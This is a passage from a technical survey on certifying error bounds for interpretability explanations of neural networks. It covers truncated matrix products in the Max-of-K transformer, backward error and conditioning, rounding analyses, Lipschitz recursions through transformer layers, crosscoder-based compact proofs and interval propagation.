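The estimate is too high partly because it describes a typical entry, whereas a row difference is a maximum. The largest gap in the true product occurs where the signs agree more than usual, so multiplying norms discards less cancellation there. The model's remainder is also larger than random matrices would produce. The bound of 97.06 is 74 times the random average of 1.31. The estimate still has the right order of magnitude, as expected from such a crude argument.

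The estimate also suggests that the overstatement grows with width. At a width of 1,000, taking absolute values would overstate the error by a factor of about 25 per multiplication, or about 16,000 over three, if the remainders still looked random.

Some of the sign information can be kept with little extra computation. Gross and colleagues have a version of the inequality that subtracts the average row of the left-hand matrix, keeps the signs in that average, and takes absolute values only of each row's difference from it. This helps when the rows have a lot in common. In Max-of-K it made almost no difference, changing 7.94 to 8.05 and 5.67 to 5.66, because removing the largest singular components had already removed what the rows shared.

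### Which rows matter

A single maximum for a whole matrix does not show where the error is. Suppose a remainder shifts the attention scores by 10 when the last token is 17 and by at most 0.1 otherwise, and the model can tolerate a shift of 1. A proof that uses one maximum for all rows has to allow for a shift of 10 on every input, so it certifies nothing. A proof that uses a separate maximum for each row certifies every input except those that end in 17, which are one in 64.

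Keeping the rows separate takes little extra work, since the row-difference inequality already gives a number for each row. But within a row, the proof still uses the largest gap between any two tokens, even for pairs whose gap is small.

In the real model, for seed 123, the errors tend to be larger when the query and key tokens are larger. Gross and colleagues suggest that the training data causes this. When the largest number is high, the second largest is more likely to be far below it, so the model can tolerate more noise there. If so, the errors are concentrated where they do the least damage, and a bound that applies the largest error to every comparison doesn't account for this.

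### Truncating each factor separately

These losses all make a true error look larger than it is. But truncating each component separately can also make the true error itself large. Take the diagonal matrices $A = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 10)$, whose product is $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$. There are two obvious ways to reduce $A$ to rank one:

| Entry of $A$ kept | Error in $A$ | Result after multiplying by $B$ | Error in the product |
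|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (10%) | diag(0.1, 0) | 10 (100%) |
| 1 | 10 (100%) | diag(0, 10) | 0.1 (1%) |

By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the 10 gives the better approximation of $A$, but it removes the largest entry of the product. Keeping the 1 approximates $A$ poorly but $AB$ very well, because $B$ nearly erases the direction that $A$ stretches most. If we keep the 10, the standard bound is 10% of $10 \times 10$, or 10, which equals the true error, so a method that always assumed some cancellation would underestimate it.

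*Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) notes that a goal other than closeness to the original matrix requires a different method. A component inside a network matters for its effect on the inputs it receives and on the matrices that follow.

Data-aware truncation chooses a low-rank replacement $\hat A$ that makes $(A - \hat A)X$ small, rather than $A - \hat A$ itself. The columns of $X$ are inputs that the component receives, so errors in directions that never occur in $X$ are ignored. This is a weakness in a proof because $X$ is usually a sample, and an input outside the sample may point in an ignored direction.

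Product-aware truncation uses the neighbouring matrix in place of the data and makes $(A - \hat A)B$ small. In the example, this selects the entry 1. The direct way is to compute $AB$ and truncate it, but some methods avoid the full multiplication. *Tighter Low-rank Approximation via Sampling the Leveraged Element* (2014) computes a low-rank approximation of a product from only a sample of its entries, chosen using the row norms of one matrix and the column norms of the other. It also shows that approximating a matrix $Y$ first and then forming $\hat Y\hat Y^{\mathsf T}$ gives weaker bounds than approximating $YY^{\mathsf T}$ directly.

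*Single Pass PCA of Matrix Products* (Wu, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that approximates the product of two matrices while reading each matrix only once. The method compresses both matrices with the same random projection and records the exact length of every column. It estimates an entry of the product from the exact lengths of the two columns involved and the angle between their compressed versions. It then fits a low-rank matrix to a sample of these estimates. The error guarantee, which holds with high probability, depends on how close the product is to low rank, whether or not the factors are close to low rank themselves.

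The method needs many samples when the product is much smaller than its factors, for instance because many columns of one matrix are perpendicular to those of the other. This is true of the remainders in Max-of-K. Extensive cancellation seems hard to detect with sampling methods as well as with norms.

Shamrai studies the related choice of whether to compress several matrices separately or place them side by side and compress them together. The method merges a group of matrices only if a computed bound on the relative error is below a chosen tolerance. The fastest of the three merging rules is conservative and the most accurate takes longer, so there is a trade-off between running time and tightness even without a chain of multiplications.

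Gross and colleagues already take the product into account in some of their truncation. The first part they remove from each embedding matrix (the matrices with a row for every token) lies along the leading singular direction of the whole query-key product, and the later parts come from the SVDs of individual matrices. Better truncation improves the explained part, but it still leaves remainders whose product the proof must bound.

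### The pessimistic argument

The argument that compact proofs will fail on large networks has five premises. Gross and colleagues don't present it in this form, but their results provide most of its support.

1. *A short proof can use only cheap summaries of each remainder, such as its norm.* This is an observation about known methods. According to Gross and colleagues, the Frobenius norm is the best bound they know on the largest singular value that a proof can always verify in less time than a full SVD takes. Yet they also remark that getting below $vd^2$ operations (where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ the width) might seem infeasible with anything like that method, and then do it with the repeated row-difference inequality, which gives a much tighter bound. No theorem says that the list of cheap summaries is complete. A short proof could also afford to multiply the whole chain by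 a few vectors, for example.

2. *Those summaries are consistent with the remainders combining in the worst possible way.* For the summaries discussed so far, this is a theorem with a short proof. For norms, choose rank-one matrices whose directions line up. For the repeated inequality, make every entry of the first three matrices positive without changing its size. Then rearrange each row of the last matrix so that all the largest entries share one column and all the smallest share another. The summaries stay the same, nothing cancels, and the row difference equals the bound. A richer summary would need a new proof, and the premise might be false for it.

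3. *The worst case is far larger than the truth.* In Max-of-K this is a measurement, and seed 123 is not unusual. Across the 151 models the row difference of the remainder averages 1.99. The bound from four spectral norms averages 46.8, and the bound from four Frobenius norms averages 2,670. For random matrices, the growth of the gap with $\sqrt n$ is a mathematical fact. For any other trained network, someone would have to measure it, and the diagonal example shows that the gap can be zero.

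4. *Ruling out the worst case requires either multiplying the components out or finding a structural reason why the errors don't line up.* This is partly observation and partly conjecture. Gross and colleagues attribute their loose bound to not understanding how the matrices combine, and they found no way around the multiplication. But partial multiplication already gives a bound of 5.67, so the choice is not all or nothing. Showing that no other route exists would require a lower bound on the length of every possible proof, which they don't attempt.

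5. *For remainders that look like noise, no short reason exists.* This is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as one: "We speculate that in many cases, there is no short human-interpretable description" of why noise and approximation errors fail to build up from layer to layer. As an example it cites work on error correction in randomly initialized networks, where no training has put any structure into the weights.

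The published speculation is too weak to support the argument, because it is limited to "many cases" and to descriptions that a person could understand. A computer search might find a short proof that a proof checker accepts but nobody finds illuminating, and such a proof would still give a guarantee, though not an explanation. The speculation as written is already discouraging for someone who wants to use compact proofs to measure understanding, but less so for someone who only wants a certified bound.

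The argument also depends on how strictly one reads its first premise. If a short proof could only ever use separate summaries of the remainders, the last two premises would be unnecessary, because a structural reason is a fact about several remainders at once. The first premise is more plausible as a description of what a proof can do by default. On that reading, the disagreement is about whether some short argument, or some calculation that takes little compute, can account for several remainders together.

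The remainders in Max-of-K may also not be noise, even though each looks random separately. The row difference of their product is about four standard deviations above the average that Gross and colleagues found in 100 random replacements. So the four remainders have some structure when multiplied together, and it makes the error larger. A proof that assumed the remainders were typical random matrices would have predicted an error about 30% too small.

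## Backward error and conditioning

Numerical analysts have long faced a similar problem with rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so almost every operation adds a tiny error, and a long calculation can contain millions of them. To avoid following each error to the output, analysts often ask how much the data would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right, and how sensitive the true answer is to a change of that size. For an explanation made of truncated matrices, the size of the change is known immediately, but the sensitivity is hard to determine.

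### Forward and backward error

The forward error is the error in the output. The backward error is the smallest change to the input or weights that would make the output exactly right. Suppose a program computes $x - 99$ for $x = 100$ and returns 1.1 instead of 1. The forward error is 10%. But 1.1 is the right answer for $x = 100.1$, so the backward error is 0.1%. The condition number is the factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change in its data, and here it is 100.

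For a function $f$ and a computed result $\hat y$, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, define the backward error as

$$\min\{\varepsilon : \hat y = f(x + \Delta x),\ |\Delta x| \le \varepsilon |x|\},$$

where the inequality applies to each entry of $x$ separately. To a first approximation,

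$$\text{forward error} \;\le\; \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error}.$$

An algorithm is backward stable if its backward error is small on every input, usually a few times the unit roundoff $u$. The unit roundoff is the largest relative error from rounding one number, about $10^{-16}$ in double precision. A large forward error can come from a bad algorithm or a sensitive problem, and *BEAN* (Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that backward error separates the two. James Wilkinson developed this style of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* (1996) is the standard account, and recent work on neural networks takes its basic lemma from that book.

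The classic example is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. Let $x = (1.01, 1)$ and $y = (1.01, -1.02)$. The exact answer is $1.0201 - 1.02 = 0.0001$. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 and returns 0, a forward error of 100%. But 0 is the exact answer for a slightly different $x$, with the first entry 0.0049% smaller and the second 0.0049% larger, so the backward error is 0.0049%. The condition number is the total size of the two products divided by the size of the answer, $(1.0201 + 1.02)/0.0001$, or 20,401. Multiplying it by the backward error gives the forward error of 100%.

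No useful forward bound can cover every pair of vectors, because the relative error can grow without limit as the vectors approach perpendicular. The backward bound is unaffected. Kellison and colleagues show that for any two vectors with two entries, each entry needs to change by at most about $1.5u$. Bhola and Duraisamy (2024), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic*, derive a similar forward bound for computing $ab + c$ with a single rounding, $u(|a||b| + |c|)/|ab + c|$, which grows without limit as the two terms cancel.

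### Truncation as a change of weights

An explanation that truncates a weight matrix describes a nearby network exactly. If the explanation replaces each weight matrix $A_i + E_i$ with $A_i$, its output is what a network with weights $A_i$ would compute. This holds even with nonlinear functions between the matrices, because only the weights have changed.

The size of the change is the spectral norm of the remainder, which equals the first dropped singular value. Finding it takes an SVD of each matrix but doesn't require multiplying the matrices together.

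What remains is the conditioning of the chain. For a product of matrices, a natural measure is the product of the norms divided by the norm of the product:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|A_1\|\,\|A_2\|\cdots\|A_k\|}{\|A_1A_2\cdots A_k\|}.$$

This ratio is always at least 1. Dividing the standard bound from the previous section by the norm of the product shows that the relative error of the whole is at most $\kappa\big(\prod_i(1+\delta_i) - 1\big)$, where $\delta_i$ is the relative error of component $i$. If four components each have a relative error of 1%, a $\kappa$ of 100 raises the earlier limit of 4.06% to 406%.

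Take $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $B = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$. Both have spectral norm 1, but their product is $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 0.01)$, so $\kappa = 100$. The table shows three changes to $A$, each 1% of its norm:

| Change to $A$ | New product | Relative change in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes 1.01 | diag(0.0101, 0.01) | 1% |
| 0.01 becomes 0.02 | diag(0.01, 0.02) | 100% |
| 0.01 becomes 0 | diag(0.01, 0) | 100% |

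The last row is the best rank-one approximation of $A$. Its backward error is only 1%, but the chain magnifies this a hundredfold.

Beuzeville and colleagues measure each entry's change relative to the entry itself, which accounts for how a matrix is scaled. In this example, their measure gives the same bound on the output. The example becomes perfectly conditioned, since changing every entry of $A$ by at most 1% changes every entry of the product by at most 1%. But truncation sets an entry to zero, which is a change of 100%. The condition number therefore falls from 100 to 1, while the backward error rises from 1% to 100%.

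For the four remainders in Max-of-K, $\kappa$ is the familiar factor by which multiplying the remainders' norms overstates the size of the remainders' product. Calling it a condition number doesn't tighten the bound. The factor is about 4 with spectral norms and 160 with Frobenius norms, and the averages over all 151 models give about 3.9 and 144.

For a proof, a high ratio is harmful in the explained parts, where small errors can then overwhelm the result. It is helpful in the remainders, because it means that their product is much smaller than the product of their norms.

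Certifying a low ratio takes little computation because it requires only a lower bound on the norm of the product, which comes from multiplying the chain by one well-chosen vector. For the query-key product, this takes about 6,000 multiplications, compared with about 260,000 to multiply out the four matrices. For seed 123, it would show that the norm is at least about 7,400. Certifying a high ratio requires ruling out large stretching in every direction, which no single vector can do. The single-vector calculation therefore helps with the explained parts but not with the remainders.

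### When no nearby network exists

Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, notes that backward error guarantees generally don't compose, so the whole may not have a small backward error even if each part does. A backward error for the whole may not even exist, because the computed result can fall outside the exact function's range.

Matrix multiplication shows how this happens. Each column of $AB$ is $A$ times one column of $B$. The rounding errors in that column are equivalent to a small change in $A$, so the computation is backward stable column by column. But each column needs its own change to $A$, and in general no single pair of nearby matrices accounts for all of them. For example, multiply the column $(1.1, 1.3)$ by the row $(1.1, 1.3)$ and round to two digits:

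$$\begin{pmatrix}1.21 & 1.43\\ 1.43 & 1.69\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 1.4\\ 1.4 & 1.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rounded matrix has rank two, so no column times a row can equal it, however much one changes the entries.

Kellison and colleagues found that two backward stable programs can be safely composed as long as they don't both assign backward error to a variable they share. In a matrix product, all the columns share $A$. In a transformer, all positions in the text share the same weights, so rounding errors at different positions may require different changes to the same weight matrix.

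A truncated explanation avoids this difficulty when it uses the same altered matrix everywhere. In Max-of-K, however, the query matrix $E_q$ and the key matrix $\bar E$ both contain the model's token embedding, and Gross and colleagues remove different parts from each. The two truncated matrices generally don't correspond to a single embedding, so they describe a nearby model only if that model is allowed to use separate embeddings for queries and keys.

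Their proofs also keep all 35 low-rank terms of the expansion, which is more accurate than multiplying the four truncated matrices. But the sum of those terms isn't obviously a product of four nearby matrices. Backward error analysis suits a transcoder even less, because a transcoder has different internal units from the MLP it replaces, and there may be no small change to the MLP's weights that reproduces it. In such cases one has to bound the layer's forward error directly, as Ladner and Althoff do.

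### Whether a nearby network is good enough

According to Bhola and Duraisamy, a computed solution is reliable if its backward error is smaller than the uncertainty already in the input. This is a standard reason for numerical analysts to be satisfied with a small backward error. For example, if an engineer knows a length only to within 1%, the exact answer for a length that differs by 0.1% is as good as the data allow.

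The computer stores trained weights exactly, so they are not uncertain in the way measurements are, and a guarantee about a model applies to those particular numbers. Training is partly random, and the 151 Max-of-K models have different weights but almost the same accuracy. This shows that many sets of weights work, but not that every set near a working one also works.

The argument therefore needs a substitute for uncertainty in the data. One candidate, which these papers on rounding don't propose, is the network's tolerance to quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits. Rounding to 8 bits typically changes each weight by at most about 0.4% of the largest weight in its matrix. If the network works just as well afterwards, such changes appear to be harmless, and a truncation of similar size might be too.

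This inference is weak because the effect of an error depends on how it is distributed as well as on its size. Quantization scatters small errors over all the weights, while truncation removes whole directions. In the diagonal example, two changes of the same size altered the product by 1% and by 100%. Also, a quantization test measures performance on a sample of inputs, so it supports an estimate rather than a proof.

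### Relative error and margins

Even a small relative error in the output may be too large. When a model picks the highest score, the error matters only relative to the margin, the difference between the top two scores. If the scores are 1,000 and 999, errors of 0.1% can produce a tie. If they are 0.01 and −5, an error of 0.1 in the first is 1,000% of its value but can't change the choice.

The same thing happens inside Max-of-K. The error bound, the product of the remainders' four spectral norms, averages only about 0.4% of the first singular value of the query-key product, which would be an excellent guaranteed accuracy in most numerical work. But that singular value summarizes the scores for every query and every key, while the model's decision depends on the gap between two entries in one row. An error as large as the bound could reverse the order of tokens six steps apart.

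One version of backward error takes margins into account by measuring the smallest change to the weights that would alter the model's answer. Beuzeville and colleagues report that computing a classifier's backward error requires finding an optimal adversarial attack, the smallest deliberate change that produces a given wrong answer. They credit this result to their 2021 paper with Boudier and Pralet. A proof that no weight change smaller than $\rho$ alters the answer on a given input would guarantee that every truncation with a backward error below $\rho$ leaves that answer unchanged.

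This would be a valid replacement for the argument from uncertain data, but it would again require worst-case composition. Although the explanation makes one particular change to the weights, the proof would have to cover every change of that size, including the most harmful.

### Rounding analyses of neural networks

The most complete backward error analysis of neural networks is by Beuzeville and colleagues. They study networks that alternate weight matrices $A_i$ with activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied to each entry. They prove that, for a given input, the output computed with rounding is the exact output of a network with weights $A_i + \Delta A_i$. To first order, each entry of $A_i$ changes by a relative amount of at most

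$$\Big(n + \frac{\ell}{\kappa_\varphi}\Big)u.$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, $\ell u$ bounds the relative rounding error in evaluating the activation function, and $\kappa_\varphi$ is that function's condition number. The proof goes layer by layer, expressing the rounding in the first layer as a change to the first matrix, then taking the computed values as the exact input to the second layer. The layers have separate weights, so the changes don't conflict. But the nearby network depends on the input, whereas truncation gives one nearby network for all inputs.

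Dividing by $\kappa_\varphi$ makes the backward error large where the activation function is nearly flat. For example, tanh levels off at 1 for large inputs, and its condition number at an input of 5 is about 0.0009. A small relative error in its output therefore corresponds to a relative change in its input about 1,100 times as large. Forward error stays small there, because the output barely responds to changes in the input.

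Other researchers avoid the division by using forward error for some steps. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) treats errors in matrix multiplication as changes to the weights but bounds errors in the activation function at the function's output. It uses this analysis to decide how many digits to keep when summing each dot product. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), which studies a small version of GPT-2, uses forward error for layers that write directly to the residual stream. No activation function follows those layers, so their output error enters the stream unchanged.

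Beuzeville and colleagues tested their bounds on two networks that classify FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with about 90% accuracy. The true backward error is too hard to compute, so they estimated it with a linear approximation on ten test images at each stage of training. A probabilistic version of the bound replaces $n$, the number of inputs to a layer, with about $\sqrt n$, which makes the matrix-multiplication part about 22 times smaller in layers with 500 inputs. This version was still rather pessimistic on the trained networks, and a much closer fit required the further assumption that the weights average zero.

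The convolutional network, in which some layers apply the same small filter across the whole image, had about a tenth of the backward error of the fully connected network, but its forward error was of the same order of magnitude. Its condition number was therefore about ten times larger. The researchers computed condition numbers from the network's derivatives at each test image. A compact proof couldn't repeat this computation for every possible input without becoming as long as the brute-force proof.

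At low precision, the worst-case bound can fail. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) gives the classical constant as $nu/(1-nu)$, which is valid only when $nu$ is below 1. In 16-bit half precision, $u$ is 1/2,048, so the bound doesn't apply to dot products with 2,048 or more terms.

For transformers, *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) combines rounding errors from attention, normalization and the residual stream in one forward-error theorem. A block that adds $f(x)$ to $x$ can enlarge an incoming error by a factor of up to $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the spectral norm of the matrix of derivatives of $f$. If $\rho$ were 0.5 in each of 24 blocks, the combined factor would be nearly 17,000. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) analyzes a single block that the researchers constructed to carry out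 a known algorithm. They compute a rounding bound from the weights and the permitted range of inputs, so the bound also covers inputs they never ran. They warn that it may be conservative.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how loose such bounds are. Their system lets customers check whether a cloud provider ran the model it promised, even though different chips round differently. For individual operations in transformers, the guaranteed rounding bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than thresholds set from measured differences between chips. When two parties disagree about an output, the system therefore narrows the dispute to one operation whose inputs both accept, and applies the bound only there instead of carrying worst-case errors through the whole network.

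Bounds this loose are often still useful in rounding analysis because the initial errors are so small. In 32-bit single precision, the unit roundoff is about 0.000006%, so a thousandfold overestimate is still only 0.006%. If an explanation omits 1% of a component, the same overestimate gives 1,000%.

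## Bounding error through nonlinear layers

Expanding a product into separate error terms works only for matrices. A transformer also has ReLU, softmax and normalization steps, and applying one of these to a sum doesn't generally give the sum of its outputs on each term. Two numbers per layer are still enough to bound the error from layer to layer: the new error the explanation introduces at that layer, and the largest factor by which the layer can amplify the error it receives.

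### The layer recursion

Let $a_l$ be the network's values after layer $l$ and $b_l$ the explanation's values at the same point, so the error there is $e_l = \|a_l - b_l\|$. The network computes $a_l = f^l(a_{l-1})$. If the real layer received the explanation's values instead, its output would be $f^l(b_{l-1})$. Subtracting this and adding it back gives

$$a_l - b_l = \big[f^l(a_{l-1}) - f^l(b_{l-1})\big] + \big[f^l(b_{l-1}) - b_l\big].$$

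The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the layer. Its size is at most $K_l e_{l-1}$, where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The size of the second bracket is the defect $d_l$, the error that the explanation makes at this layer when it starts from its own values at the layer before. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

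$$e_l \;\le\; K_l\,e_{l-1} + d_l.$$

If the explanation starts from the exact input, applying this at every layer gives

$$e_N \;\le\; d_N + K_N d_{N-1} + K_N K_{N-1} d_{N-2} + \cdots + K_N K_{N-1}\cdots K_2\, d_1.$$

The table shows the bound when every layer has a defect of 0.01 and the same constant $K$.

| $K$ | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 168,000 |
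| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With $K = 2$, the first layer's defect doubles eleven times and accounts for half of the 12-layer total. With $K = 0.9$, each layer shrinks earlier errors as it adds its own, and the bound stays below 0.1 however deep the network is. The bound therefore depends far more on $K$ than on the size of the defects. Halving every defect only halves the bound, while lowering $K$ from 2 to 1 makes it about 340 times smaller at 12 layers.

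This recursion could combine the bounds Ladner and Althoff prove for each layer into one bound for the whole network. It would need a Lipschitz constant for every layer, and the input sets in their proofs would have to contain the explanation's own values.

The recursion, like a product of norms, ignores the error's direction and any cancellation between defects. Weighting each defect by the gradient of the output instead would describe its effect more closely.

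### Layers that add to the residual stream

For a layer that computes $x + \phi(x)$, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a bound of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$, the same kind of bound as in the rounding analysis of transformer blocks. This bound is never below 1, so it cannot produce the favourable case in the last row of the table.

The bound can also greatly overestimate how much a layer amplifies error. If $\phi(x) = -0.5x$, the layer computes $x - 0.5x$ and halves every error. The Lipschitz constant of $\phi$ is 0.5, so the bound is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ per layer, while the layer's true constant is 0.5. Over 12 such layers, the bound allows an error to grow 130-fold, but the layers shrink it to 0.02% of its original size. With a defect of 0.01 at every layer, the recursion limits the final error to 2.6 using the bound and 0.02 using the true constant.

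*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) shows that if $\phi$ has Lipschitz constant $\alpha$, then $L$ layers of the form $x + \phi(x)$ multiply the distance between two inputs by a factor between $(1-\alpha)^L$ and $(1+\alpha)^L$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the layer $x - 0.5x$ reaches the lower limit and $x + 0.5x$ reaches the upper one. Both have the same constant because it measures how much $\phi$ can change an error, but not whether the change shrinks or grows the error.

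The theory of differential equations has a measure that keeps the sign, called the logarithmic norm. For a matrix $M$ it is

$$\mu(M) = \lim_{h\to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hM\| - 1}{h},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With the spectral norm, it equals the largest eigenvalue of $(M + M^{\mathsf T})/2$. Unlike an ordinary norm it can be negative: for multiplication by −0.5, the norm is 0.5 and the logarithmic norm is −0.5.

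*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) applies the logarithmic norm to neural ODEs, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation. If the logarithmic norm of the equation's derivative matrix never exceeds $\delta$, the distance between two solutions grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta T}$ over a time $T$, so a negative $\delta$ guarantees that errors shrink.

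An ordinary layer takes one full step instead of following a smooth path, so it needs a slightly different bound. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves one. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ and $v$ an error of length 1. For a step of size 1,

$$\|v + Gv\|^2 = 1 + 2\,v\cdot Gv + \|Gv\|^2 \;\le\; 1 - 2m + M^2,$$

provided that $v\cdot Gv \le -m$ and $\|Gv\| \le M$ for every such $v$. For $x - 0.5x$, both $m$ and $M$ are 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.25 and the layer stretches errors by a factor of at most 0.5, which is exactly right. The bound also helps when $\phi$ moves errors sideways. With $m = 0$ and $M = 0.5$ it gives a factor of 1.12 per layer, or 3.8 over 12 layers, compared with 130 from the triangle inequality.

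Proving a value of $m$ for a trained layer is difficult. In an MLP with ReLU units, $G = W_{\text{out}} D\, W_{\text{in}}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for active units and zeros for inactive ones. The inequality has to hold for every pattern of active units that can occur, and checking it requires considering the two weight matrices together, whereas a product of norms uses the norm of each matrix separately.

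The possible gain is also limited. If a layer ignores some direction of the residual stream, an error in that direction passes through unchanged, so $K$ is at least 1. A layer that shrank every error would also shrink the differences the network uses to distinguish inputs.

### Lipschitz constants of real layers

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the constant of an MLP is at most the product of the spectral norms of its two weight matrices. The exact constant is the most that the MLP can stretch a small change in its input, over all the patterns of active units that can occur, and $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Computing it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

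Softmax on its own does not amplify error. If its output weights are $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its derivative matrix has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most 1/2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2.

Dot-product attention, however, has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. For example, suppose a one-dimensional head has queries, keys and values equal to the tokens, and the three tokens are at 0, 10 and −10. The token at 0 attends equally to all three, so its output is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes its output to about 0.67, which is 67 times the movement. If the other two tokens are at 100 and −100, the ratio for very small movements is about 6,700. This ratio grows without limit, as the square of the distance between the tokens, so a constant exists only if the inputs are bounded.

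Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so its output has limited length. But dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges errors. Software usually adds 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root, which limits the enlargement to a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.00001}$, or about 316, before any learned scaling. On typical inputs the factor may be below 1, but a constant that bounds it for all inputs has to allow for 316. In a transformer with 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, each preceded by LayerNorm, the triangle inequality would then allow errors to grow by a factor of about $10^{60}$, even if every other operation had a constant of 1.

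*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives Lipschitz bounds for a synthetic four-block transformer whose residual stream is only 8 numbers wide. The bounds for the four blocks are 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7, and their product is about 57,000. With a defect of 0.01 at each block, the recursion would bound the accumulated error by 31, which is nearly as large as the bound for the 12 layers with $K = 2$.

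### A compact proof from a crosscoder

*Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the recursion to an explanation of a language model. A crosscoder is a network trained to represent a model's activity at many layers with one shared list of features. Its encoder turns the activity into a list $u$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each layer has its own decoder matrix $W^l_{\text{dec}}$, which turns $u$ back into an approximation of that layer's activity. Earlier compact proofs required someone to write a new argument for every model and task. A procedure that turns any crosscoder into a proof would remove that work.

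The researchers mainly studied TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-block model that writes simple children's stories. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and their crosscoder has 1,536 features that reconstruct the activity at 17 points in the model.

In the proof, the explanation's values at layer $l$ are $W^l_{\text{dec}}u$, and the recursion becomes

$$\|a_l - W^l_{\text{dec}}u\| \;\le\; K_l\,\|a_{l-1} - W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u\| + \|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - W^l_{\text{dec}}u\|.$$

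The proof only has to show that $u$ reconstructs the input closely, regardless of how the encoder found $u$, and bound the defect (the last term) at each layer. It then adds the distance between the final reconstruction and the correct output, which we can compute directly.

To bound the defect, the researchers introduce a function $g_v$ for each feature $v$, which approximates what the real layer does with that feature alone. This splits the defect into two parts:

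$$\Big\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\| + \sum_v \big\|g_v(u_v) - u_v W^l_{\text{dec}}\hat e_v\big\|,$$

where $\hat e_v$ picks out feature $v$. The second part is the single-feature error, which compares a feature's own effect with what the decoder predicts at the next layer. Each of its terms depends on one number, $u_v$, so a proof can approximate it in advance and look it up for each input. The first part is the interaction between features, and it would be zero if the layer simply added up the effects of separate features.

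In an MLP, features interact when several of them feed the same neuron. The researchers keep only the feature that contributes most to each neuron and count the rest as error. Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −1 to a neuron's input. The neuron receives 3 and outputs 3, as it would with the largest contribution alone, so the true error is 0. But adding the absolute values of the other two contributions gives an error of 2. Like the bounds on matrix products, this bound ignores cancellation between contributions of opposite sign.

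In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, averaged over neurons, layers and inputs. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, to 80% with an increase of about 20%, and to 92% with an increase of 25%. The trade-off was similar in models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

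Reconstruction error understates the harm the penalty does. The researchers also measured fidelity, the fraction of the damage from deleting an MLP that the reconstruction repairs. In the second layer, the penalty that gives an 80% share halves fidelity. A weaker penalty gives a better compromise. With it, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retains 63% of the full reconstruction's fidelity, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without a penalty.

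Some networks may need their interactions. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, each neuron combines a sine and a cosine that both carry information. When the researchers pushed the dominant share above 60%, the reconstruction broke down.

The researchers describe the bounds within a single MLP layer as non-vacuous, based on the dominant feature's share. The bounds for the whole model are vacuous. Fidelity falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so the explanation accounts for little of what the final MLP does. Errors building up from layer to layer probably don't cause this fall, because the encoder reads the model's true activity at every layer. A proof has to handle both the poor reconstruction in the later layers and any error the recursion carries forward.

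The proof is incomplete as well as loose. It assumes that every layer has a Lipschitz constant, but attention has one only on bounded inputs. For attention, the researchers have a partial decomposition in which few pairs of features interact strongly. They haven't analyzed LayerNorm in detail, though they suggest training models without it. They expect that better decompositions, such as treating several leading features at each neuron together, could tighten the bounds but would make the proof longer.

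### Propagating sets instead of norms

A norm reduces what is known about an error to one number. Verification software often instead tracks a set containing every value the network could take at a given point, and computes a new set after each operation.

The simplest sets are intervals. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $0.5x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Intervals don't record that two quantities come from the same source, so interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. This is called the dependency problem. It also affects the residual layer above, where interval arithmetic puts $x - 0.5x$ between −1.5 and 1.5, the same threefold overstatement as the triangle inequality.

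Intervals in several dimensions form a box with sides parallel to the axes, which causes a second problem, the wrapping effect. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is 1.41 times as wide as the original. Repeating this eight times makes the square 16 times as wide, even though eight rotations alone would return the original square to its starting position. Every layer of a network mixes its coordinates, so the box has to grow in a similar way each time.

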